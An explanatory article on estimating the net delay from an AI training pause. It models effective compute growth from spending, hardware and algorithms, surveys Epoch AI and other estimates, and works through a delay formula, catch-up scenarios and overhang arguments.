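# How to estimate the delay that a pause in AI training causes

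## What a pause can freeze, and what counts as delay

An AI training pause is a period in which developers stop training AI systems more capable than the ones they already have, whether by choice, by agreement with one another, or by government order. A twelve-month pause may delay AI development by less than twelve months, because during the pause chip makers can keep designing better chips, researchers can keep finding more efficient ways to train, and investors can keep raising money. A developer that resumes training with these advantages may advance faster than before, and would then reach a given capability with a delay shorter than the pause.

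The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the idea of an industry-wide pause to the public on 22 March 2023. The open letter, which more than 31,000 people have signed, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Three months earlier, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) had argued that averting dangerous AI systems deserved consideration alongside racing to build safe ones. Critics of the letter expected a pause to build up an overhang, meaning unused capacity to raise capabilities quickly. OpenAI had already raised this concern in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post about its strategy, which said that many of its people preferred artificial general intelligence (AI generally smarter than humans) to arrive early, partly because there would then be "less of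 a compute overhang".

Critics of a pause argued in a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum that it might slow algorithmic research very slightly and would not slow hardware at all, so developers would make six months of progress in one jump when it ended. This account of their objection comes from *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

The 2026 proposals call for longer pauses. In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) outlines the plan, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* discusses an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace"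 development. An estimate of the delay from a five-year pause can be wrong by years.

### Effective compute

What a developer gets out of a training run depends on how much computation goes in and on how well the training method uses it. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. How many FLOP a developer can afford depends on its spending and on hardware price-performance, the computation that a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency captures the quality of the method. Multiplying the three gives effective compute:

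effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on a training run and each dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, so the run uses 10^26 FLOP. If researchers find a method that reaches the same result with half the computation, a run of the same size counts as 2 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, as though the developer had spent twice the money on the old method.

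Because the inputs multiply, their growth is easier to follow in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. Growth rates in OOM add, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose a developer's spending grows by 0.5 OOM a year, its hardware price-performance by 0.1 and its algorithmic efficiency by 0.4. Its effective compute then grows by 1.0 OOM a year, which matches the tenfold growth from multiplying the factors (3.2 × 1.26 × 2.5). If spending stopped growing, hardware and algorithms would still add 0.5 OOM a year. All the worked examples use these round numbers, which are not current estimates. The Epoch AI figures in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) are yearly factors of 5 for training compute (spending and hardware together), 1.37 for hardware alone and 3 for algorithms.

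Algorithmic progress, also called software progress, is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given capability. Another measure of it is the gain in capability from a fixed amount of computation, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes both. The paper gives an example from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute.

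In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, software efficiency gains apply to every chip already in place, while hardware efficiency gains apply only to new chips. So a developer that buys nothing during a pause can use new algorithms on the day it resumes, but it still has to buy better chips.

### What developers stop when they pause

People have used "pause" for restrictions that allow very different activities to continue. A frozen input is an input to AI progress that stops growing during the pause.

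| Kind of pause | What stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a size limit | Growth of the largest runs | Chip purchases, research trials, algorithmic work on smaller models |
| No growth in a developer's compute | Growth of the developer's stock of chips | Algorithmic work on the existing chips; improvement in the chips on sale |
| A cut in compute | Use of part of the existing stock | Algorithmic work, with fewer trials |
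| No algorithmic research | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Larger runs with known methods |
| A halt to all of these | Larger runs, compute growth and algorithmic research | Hardware progress, unless the halt reaches chip makers |

The 2023 letter belongs in the first row. Its signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". They quoted a milder idea from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. This would slow the growth of compute without freezing it. At the strict end of the range, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a "Halt", a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and deployment.

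Much of the practical difference between these proposals is in how they treat experiment compute, the computation used for research trials rather than for the final training of a released model. A developer's R&D compute consists of experiments, AI research agents and final training. A size limit on training runs leaves most experiments alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests something stricter as its first option, a temporary ban on improving frontier capabilities, including those of internal models. A government could enforce the ban by making companies spend all their compute on inference, which means running existing models for customers. This would stop experiments as well as large training runs, while leaving the chips where they are.

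A ceiling in FLOP also allows effective compute to grow as algorithms improve. At 0.4 OOM of improvement a year, a run of the permitted size has 2.5 times as much effective compute after one year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must therefore monitor a growing amount of hardware, or a large amount from the start, to detect training that reaches a given capability.

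Computing capacity can also keep growing while the frontier is frozen. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it, with installed compute doubling every six months even during a pause. If the follower secretly starts training as soon as both agree to pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it waits until month 24 of the pause, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has more chips by then, although neither country's capabilities have changed. The inputs, including the rate of compute growth, are scenario assumptions, not measurements.

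### Net delay and recovered fraction

The baseline is the path that capabilities would have followed without the pause. Net delay is how much later a given capability arrives than on the baseline. The recovered fraction is the share of the pause's length that developers make up:

recovered fraction = 1 − (net delay ÷ pause length)

Suppose a developer would have reached some capability in January 2030 without a pause. It pauses for all of 2028 and reaches the capability in July 2030 instead. The net delay is six months, and the recovered fraction is one half. The illustrative growth rates produce this result if spending on training stays flat during the pause while hardware and algorithms keep improving. Effective compute then grows by 0.5 OOM that year instead of 1.0. If growth returns to its old rate afterward, the developer stays 0.5 OOM behind, which is six months of growth.

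In that example the developer recovered time only during the pause, through the inputs that were not frozen. It could recover more through catch-up growth, meaning growth faster than the baseline rate after the pause ends, for instance by immediately raising its spending to where it would have been without the pause. The fraction recovered can also be negative. If investors lose interest during the pause and growth afterwards is slower than before, the net delay is longer than the pause.

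Anyone estimating a delay has to specify whose delay they are measuring. If one company pauses and its competitors do not, that company may fall far behind its own baseline while the date when anyone first reaches the capability barely changes.

An estimate of delay also has to name the capability. A system due in the third month of a twelve-month pause will be at least nine months late, however fast the recovery, while one due two years later may arrive almost on time. Gan (2026) derives this pattern in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* for a laboratory whose compute keeps growing during the pause. In that case, the milestone just above the frozen level slips by the full length of the pause, and later ones slip by less.

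Gan's scenario begins when AI systems fully automate software engineering and ends when they dominate the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. Research compute quadruples every year, but research capacity only doubles because Gan assumes an elasticity of one half, meaning that a 1 per cent increase in compute raises capacity by about half a per cent. If capacity starts at 1, the accumulated research after t years is 2^t − 1 on Gan's scale, or 1.83 over the full 18 months. A pause over the first 12 months loses 1 unit, so the laboratory has to continue until 2^t − 1 reaches 2.83, which happens after about 23.2 months. A twelve-month pause therefore delays the end of the scenario by a little over five months, a recovered fraction of about 0.56. This result depends on the assumption that compute grows at the same pace whatever the laboratory does, which Gan lists among the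 paper's limits.

### Two limiting models

Zach Stein-Perlman describes the two extreme cases in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*. In the first model, progress follows an underlying curve and a developer that resumes training returns to it, so the recovered fraction is one for capabilities due well after the pause. In the second, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a pause of length t delays capabilities by t and the recovered fraction is zero. The choice of model matters to a leading company as well as to a regulator, because a company that pauses alone can regain its lead under the first model but loses a month of lead for each month it pauses under the second.

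Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but does not know where. He doubts full catch-up partly because teams learn by doing. A team would do better at a 10^28 FLOP training run if it had completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier, and a team that has paused lacks that year of practice. He also argues that AI progress feeds further progress. Better systems speed up research, generate useful training data, and help a company hire and keep researchers. They also bring in revenue, which attracts investment, as does the promise of more revenue. A pause interrupts all of these effects. Progress can also slow itself, since frightening capabilities could turn the public or governments against further development. But he judges that the feedback favours progress on balance, which makes a full return to the old curve less realistic.

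He argues less directly against the second model, but the sum of growth rates gives a reason to doubt it. Progress resumes exactly where it stopped only if every input stops growing during the pause, and most proposals for a pause would let at least the chip industry continue. It is uncertain how well a developer could use the inputs that kept growing. Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker a GPT-4-sized run would have been in 2018, which would help show how much capability depends on methods found between 2018 and GPT-4. Stein-Perlman also asks whether a laboratory could quickly carry out a 10^28 FLOP run without wasting most of the extra compute.

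That second question is partly about supply. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of about zero for renting chips that a cloud company already owns, and four to five years for building a chip factory from scratch. A developer that resumes training after a few months can probably get enough chips for a moderately larger run. But the whole industry can't get several years of compute growth at once unless the chips already exist.

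### The case for each side

People who expect developers to make up most of the delay from a pause usually have in mind a cap on the largest training runs. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* takes the opposite view, but a commenter on the post estimated that over a three-year pause, computation per dollar would grow 64-fold, algorithmic efficiency 64-fold and spending 8-fold, allowing a run about 32,000 times larger in effective terms. The hardware figure looks far too high. At Epoch AI's rates of 1.37 times a year for hardware and 3 times for algorithms, three years give factors of about 2.6 and 27, and with the commenter's factor of 8 for spending the product is about 560. That is still nearly three orders of magnitude, so the argument still holds, provided that companies remain willing to increase spending through three years without a new frontier model. Another commenter thought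 that a pause on only the largest models would leave "90% of the problem with overhang", because existing models are valuable enough to sustain investment in chips and research.

The post itself argues that a pause lowers demand for nearly every input. Chip companies would invest less in design and production, fewer people would enter the field, and the supporting infrastructure would grow more slowly. Much of the work also has to happen in sequence, so developers might need almost as long to use up an overhang as they would have needed without the pause. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Cruxes for overhang* adds that researchers cannot switch at once from scaling up to improving efficiency, so compute limits should cause at least a moderate delay. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this idea formally, with algorithmic progress depending on experiment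 compute. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Under the model's assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The point about demand is stronger for longer pauses. Chips have many buyers besides the companies that train frontier models, and one commenter noted that, because of existing commitments, hardware research would not shrink until a few years into a pause. A six-month pause would hardly change a chip maker's plans, but a five-year pause plausibly would.

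Part of the dispute is about which kind of pause people have in mind. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* accepts that a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back a single input while everything else continued at the same pace, and a critic in the thread accepts that after a thorough halt to AI research only the hardware would have improved much. The two sides disagree about which of these pauses a government could bring about. The way a pause ends is also in dispute. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose's contribution to the 2023 debate, David Manheim agreed that stopping and then lifting every limit at once would make a sudden leap in capabilities more likely, but said nobody was proposing that. He wanted the pause to give way to lasting rules on which systems developers may build. Such rules would prevent developers from turning all their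 spare capacity into larger runs on the first day.

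## Setting the baseline without a pause

A net delay compares two paths, one with a pause and one without, but developers can follow only one of them. The other has to be forecast, so an error in the forecast becomes an error in the estimated delay. In the earlier example, a capability arrived in July 2030 instead of January, six months late. If the January forecast was wrong and the capability would have arrived in April without a pause, the delay was only three months.

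An analyst who underestimates how much effective compute a capability needs will date it too early both with and without the pause. If growth is steady, these errors cancel and the estimated delay stays the same. Errors in growth rates don't cancel when a pause freezes some inputs and leaves others growing. The six-month delay in that example came from a shortfall of 0.5 OOM at a growth rate of 1.0 OOM a year. If algorithms had improved by 1.0 OOM a year instead of 0.4, total growth would have been 1.6 OOM a year, and the same shortfall would have caused a delay of less than four months.

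### Training compute, spending and hardware

Training compute is the best-measured input. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at a factor of 5 a year (0.7 OOM), with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6 (0.6 to 0.78 OOM). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also uses a factor of about 5 and estimates that, if the trend continued until 2030, developers could train with roughly 3,000 times more compute than today.

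A pause model needs to split this growth into spending and hardware, because a pause may freeze one and not the other. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year (0.54 OOM) and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49 (0.17 OOM). Multiplying the two factors gives 5.2, close to the measured 5. The agreement is partly luck, because the hardware figure covers only the years since 2023.

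The spending figure depends on the period and on what researchers count as a cost. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that spending had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (95 per cent interval 2.0 to 3.1). They spread the purchase price of chips over their working life and added energy and staff. Their central estimate equals 0.38 OOM a year. At that rate, a developer whose spending was frozen for a year would lose about 30 per cent less effective compute, measured in OOM, than at Epoch AI's newer rate.

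For hardware, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025 by what buyers paid, in constant dollars. The fitted trend is growth of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. But performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A one-year pause could therefore coincide with almost no hardware progress or with 0.3 OOM of it. Epoch also uses the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet and values Google's and Amazon's own chips near production cost, so an outside buyer would probably get less performance per dollar than these figures suggest.

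### Algorithmic efficiency

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ far more, partly because they measure different things. Anson Ho reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). A 2024 paper he co-wrote found a rate of about 3x a year (0.48 orders of magnitude). It covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out post-training, in which developers later teach the model to reason, among other things. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* arrives at 3.5x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a 2025 guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

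*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a higher central estimate of 6 times a year (0.78 OOM). The researchers combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and assumed that it depends on training compute, F, as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the gain in score from more compute, and b rises as algorithms and data improve. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in k change this factor a lot. It is about 4 with the LLaMA 2 models and about 20 with the LLaMA 3.1 models, and the full range is 1 to 50.

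The highest estimates are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some developer has reached it. Aaron Scher measured this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He grouped models released between 2023 and 2025 by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each level, he fitted a line through the models that set a new low for training compute. The compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 per year, and by a weighted average of about 60.

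In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic noted that the method's detailed results ranged from about 1.2 times a year to more than 19,000, which suggests that the method is unreliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were producing the high result. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the median stayed at 16 while the weighted average fell to 44. The critic's objection that developers may have tuned later models to do well on benchmarks is harder to answer. Scher expected 20 times for the coming year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

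The frontier rate is the right one for an industry-wide pause, because the estimate depends on how much the methods found during the pause will improve the first large run after it. Catch-up is faster partly because followers can train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation), which doesn't help a developer already at the frontier. In Ho's example, the industry's largest runs have used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation would let developers reach the same capability with less compute, but it wouldn't make a 10^25 FLOP run more capable. The catch-up rate matters if a company pauses alone and later has to match its competitors. It also matters to a government that limits the size of training runs, because it shows how quickly the compute needed to reach the frozen capability level falls.

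Even the frontier rate may be too high if a pause holds training compute fixed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that some of the most important improvements increase efficiency more in larger runs. One example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design it replaced, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to the scale of real training runs, they estimated that efficiency improved 2.1-fold a year, or 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. They attributed a factor of 1,309 to improvements that depend on scale, which leaves a factor of about 2.6 over the whole period for improvements that work equally well at any scale.

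If this is right, a limit on training runs would hold back much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, while the extrapolation goes to 10^23. The experiments also did not test improvements in data or post-training. Ho thinks that better data explains much of recent progress, and notes that capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. This is some evidence that progress would continue under a size limit. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed, so the rate of progress during the pause depends heavily on whether developers can keep improving their data.

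Ho's best guess for software progress as a whole, including post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. A reasonable approach is to use 6 as the central value and see how the answer changes at 2 and 10. The value of 2 suits a strict limit on the size of training runs if scale dependence turns out to be strong.

### Why growth may slow without a pause

Extending these rates in a straight line assumes that developers can keep finding money and chips at the same pace. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to doubt this. Investors are uncertain about returns, so they prefer to expand in steps and see how each step pays off before funding the next. Each step takes longer than the last, because it needs things that take longer to build. Epoch AI's estimates of the lead time, from planning a project to deploying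 the model, are:

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
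| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times move the date to about 2035. A 2.2-fold increase is about a third of an OOM, so each yearly step takes about four months longer than the one before. Getting from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five such steps, and the extra months add up to about five years. Average growth over the decade falls from 0.34 OOM a year to about 0.18.

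The argument applies to a developer's whole stock of compute. Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute by 5 times a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of that stock. It also accepted that the effect might be smaller. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, although projects that size usually take one to two years, and the lead time for each tenfold increase might grow by only four months.

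The slowdown had not shown up in spending by late 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, both faster than the 2.2x in the 2025 projection. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But this spending partly reflects decisions made a year or two earlier, so it is weak evidence about 2028.

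Chip supply is also growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times a year, half the rate for the largest training runs. Developers can make up the difference by training for longer, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months by around 2027, and runs longer than that would not make economic sense. Developers can also use a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025. A developer that started with 12 per cent and doubled its share every year would need nearly all of the world's AI compute after three years.

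Money is another limit. Epoch AI's 2023 forecasting model caps the cost of a training run at a fixed share of gross world product, with an 80 per cent interval of 0.0137 to 1.46 per cent. With world product at $117 trillion, the cap is between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. As spending approaches the cap, spending growth slows until it matches the growth of the world economy. The model starts from a run costing about $61 million in 2023. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, they would reach the low end of that range in 2027 and the high end in 2031. So the model allows for a slowdown within a few years, but the date is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's infrastructure, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

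A slower baseline can shorten the delay from a pause. Suppose growth in spending would have halved anyway, from 0.5 to 0.25 OOM a year, while hardware and algorithms still added 0.5. A one-year freeze on spending then puts the developer 0.25 OOM behind, a gap it closes in four months at 0.75 OOM a year. With the original baseline, the delay was six months. If a pause froze every input, the delay would be twelve months under either baseline.

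### Choosing a yardstick

Effective compute is convenient because the growth rates of its components add, but no one can observe it directly. Researchers can estimate the FLOP in a training run, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency from what models can do. They can instead measure capabilities directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* with a rescaled score. The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so a pause that left the frontier 7 points behind this trend would have caused a delay of about six months.

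The estimated trend depends on the starting date of the data. On the original scale, the researchers found that frontier growth rose around April 2024 from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, while a single line through the whole series gives 0.55. For a capability 1.65 units away, the whole series gives a forecast of three years, and the recent trend gives about two years and five months.

An index also hides differences between skills. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the overall index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so the overall index identifies the wrong model as the frontier if the capability of concern is software engineering.

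Time horizon is easier to interpret, since it expresses capability as the length of a human task. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* converts its capability score into a time horizon in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The fit is good (R² of 0.85), but the time horizon depends exponentially on the score, so an error of 0.1 in the score, or about two months of progress, changes the time horizon by about 45 per cent. The paper's projection for October 2028 is a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

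There is also little to check such projections against. METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, said in May 2026 that its current tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so a month-long horizon was well beyond what it could measure. By the formula, 16 hours corresponds to a score of about 3.1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 in the summer of 2025, and at 0.55 units a year the frontier would have passed 3.1 within about ten months.

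Converting effective compute into a capability score reintroduces the uncertainty about k. With k at 0.168, one OOM of effective compute adds about 0.39 to the score, but the three LLaMA families give gains from 0.28 to 0.46. It is therefore better to calculate both paths in effective compute and convert only the target, for example by finding how much effective compute a month-long time horizon would take. The delay is in months either way.

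The calculation still assumes that a given amount of effective compute produces the same capability however a developer obtains it. After a pause, more of that effective compute would come from better algorithms and less from larger training runs. If algorithms can't fully replace scale, the developer will be further behind than the calculation shows.

### The illustrative baseline and current rates

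The growth rates in the worked examples match those for "the last decade" in *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide presentation that credits Epoch AI for them. They are older than the current measurements and lower, mostly because of algorithms:

| Input | Illustrative baseline (OOM a year) | Current central estimate (OOM a year) | Range of current estimate |
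|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 with Cottier and colleagues' rate |
| Hardware price-performance | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.13–0.22 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.4 | 0.78 | 0–1.7 |
| Effective compute | 1.0 | 1.5 | Mostly depends on algorithms |

The examples use round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, but an estimate of a real delay should use current figures. With the current central estimates, a one-year freeze on spending removes 0.54 OOM of growth, which is a delay of a little over four months at 1.5 OOM a year. The delay is more than six months if algorithms improve by only 2 times a year, and less than four months if they improve by 10 times a year.

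## Calculating the delay when inputs grow independently

The simplest estimate of net delay treats spending, hardware and algorithms as separate inputs, each of which either keeps growing at its baseline rate or stops during the pause. Forecasters already separate the inputs this way, for example in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which gives a probability for each year that developers will train transformative AI, and in the forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*.

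To calculate a delay from this accounting, an analyst only has to decide which inputs stop growing. The method ignores any effect of one input on another, such as algorithmic research slowing because developers have too few chips for experiments.

### The formula

Let g be the baseline growth rate of effective compute in OOM a year, u the part of g that comes from inputs the pause doesn't restrict, and T the length of the pause in years. Suppose a capability needs d OOM more effective compute than developers have when the pause begins. At the baseline growth rate, it arrives after d/g years.

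With the pause, the free inputs add uT OOM by the time the pause ends. Assume for now that developers can use all of this on the first day, and that growth then returns to g. They still have d − uT OOM to go, so they reach the capability after T + (d − uT)/g years. Subtracting the baseline date, d/g, leaves the net delay:

D = T(1 − u/g)

The recovered fraction is u/g, which does not depend on the distance d. Every capability still out of reach on the day the pause ends is therefore delayed by the same amount, D, which is the long-run delay. Capabilities that would have arrived earlier can be delayed by more than D, up to the full length of the pause.

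The delay depends on u and g only through their ratio, so an error that raises every growth rate by the same percentage doesn't change it, but an error in a single input's growth rate does. The delay is also proportional to T, although a longer pause may stop the growth of inputs that would keep growing during a short one.

### A one-year pause, input by input

The table applies the formula to a pause of one year. The delays in the third column use the illustrative baseline, in which spending adds 0.5 OOM a year, hardware 0.1 and algorithms 0.4. The last column uses the current central estimates of 0.54, 0.17 and 0.78.

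| What the pause freezes | Growth that continues, u (OOM a year) | Long-run delay (years) | Delay at current central rates (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the size of training runs | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Algorithms | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Spending | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Spending and hardware | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Spending and algorithms | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Everything | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a one-year pause only caps the size of training runs, companies can keep raising money, buying better chips and improving their methods. They can use the whole year's growth as soon as the cap ends, so capabilities due after the pause arrive on time. *We're Not Ready* warns that a campaign for a full pause might end in a "partial pause" of this kind, with temporary bans on large training runs but none on post-training, algorithmic improvements or the expansion of hardware capacity.

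The delay is exactly zero only if investors keep funding chips that companies can't yet use for larger runs. If they raised spending half as fast during the pause, u would be 0.75 and the delay three months. Algorithmic research also has to continue undisturbed. Barnett, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used to develop each. He found that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. That supports assuming that a cap won't slow algorithmic progress for a year. The support is weaker over a longer period because the computation required for the innovations that used significant resources doubled every year. The catalogue also leaves out post-training, and Gundlach's finding that some improvements help mainly in larger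 runs is evidence against that assumption. If a cap halved the growth of algorithmic efficiency, the delay would be 0.2 years, or about ten weeks.

A one-year freeze on algorithmic progress alone delays capabilities by 0.4 years. Developers would keep scaling up training by 0.6 OOM a year with known methods, so it would hardly look like a pause from outside. The delay would build up gradually and reach 0.2 years after six months. At current central rates, stopping algorithmic progress for a year causes a longer delay than stopping spending growth for a year. That ordering is uncertain, because the delay from freezing algorithms is 0.3 years if they improve 2-fold a year and almost 0.6 years if they improve 10-fold.

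Freezing spending causes a delay of 0.5 years if spending then resumes from its frozen level and grows at the old rate. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a permanent freeze. One developer's compute budget grows 3.6-fold a year and another's stays at $1,000, but both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. At the illustrative rates, the developer with the fixed budget would fall half a year further behind every year. But in the paper's model, the gap in training loss, a measure of a model's errors, widens at first and then narrows, because the richer developer gets less and less from additional compute. An analyst who tracked training loss could therefore see a recovery while the delay in months was still growing.

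In a one-year pause, freezing hardware as well as spending adds only 0.1 years of delay, about five weeks, because price-performance grows slowly. Chip makers would have to stop increasing the amount of computation a dollar buys, which is a large intervention for such a small gain. With the current central estimate, the added delay is about six weeks.

Freezing both spending and algorithms for a year causes a delay of 0.9 years. This is close to what people usually mean by a thorough halt to AI research, in which only chips keep improving. The better chips let developers make up about five weeks of the lost year.

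If everything stops during the pause, developers resume where they left off, so the delay equals the length of the pause. This is the second of the two limiting models in AI Impacts' post on overhang. The formula reduces to the first, full catch-up, when u equals g.

The delays from freezing each input add up. Freezing spending causes a 0.5-year delay and freezing algorithms a 0.4-year delay, so freezing both causes a 0.9-year delay. An analyst can therefore work out the effect of each part of a proposal separately, as long as the inputs are independent.

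### When developers cannot use the backlog at once

Under the formula, the frontier jumps by uT OOM on the day the pause ends. In the spending example, the jump is 0.5 OOM, or about half a year of ordinary progress. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* thought a gradual, partial return to the old trend was more likely.

Suppose instead that the frontier stands still during the pause and afterwards grows at a rate g′, faster than g, until developers have used up the backlog. A capability d OOM away at the start of the pause now arrives after T + d/g′ years, where the baseline date was d/g. The delay is

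T − d(1/g − 1/g′), but never less than T(1 − u/g)

Each OOM of catch-up growth takes 1/g′ years instead of 1/g, which shortens the delay by the difference. Once the backlog is gone, the lower growth limit applies because the developer can grow only as fast as its inputs.

In the earlier example of a one-year spending freeze, with g′ = 2, a capability 0.5 OOM away arrives three months after the pause ends, at month 15. Without the pause it would have arrived at month 6, so it is 0.75 years late. A capability 1.0 OOM away arrives at month 18, which is 0.5 years late. Developers have used the whole backlog by then, so everything further away is also 0.5 years late.

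| Growth after the pause, g′ (OOM a year) | Delay at d = 0.5 (years) | Delay at d = 1.0 | Delay at d = 1.5 | Time to use the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no catch-up) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Never |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 year |
| 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 months |
| 4.0 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 months |
| No limit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

Developers take uT/(g′ − g) to use the backlog. This time grows with the backlog, so full recovery takes longer after a pause that freezes less input growth. A one-year cap on run size alone freezes no inputs and leaves a backlog of 1.0 OOM, which developers need a year to use at g′ = 2. A capability due on the day the cap ends arrives six months late, and only capabilities at least 2.0 OOM from the start arrive on time.

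The rate g′ is hard to estimate because it depends on what the backlog consists of. Developers can use new algorithms immediately, but they can use better chips only as they buy them, and unspent money helps only after someone has built working data centres with it. By Epoch AI's rule that lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in a developer's compute, using saved money to scale up by half an OOM at once would add about six months to projects that may already take a year or more. If the companies bought and installed the chips during the pause, they could use the same half OOM on the first day after it ends.

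Developers could also catch up by moving chips from serving customers to training. But Epoch AI expected them to do this for a year or two even without a pause, so the baseline may already include this shift.

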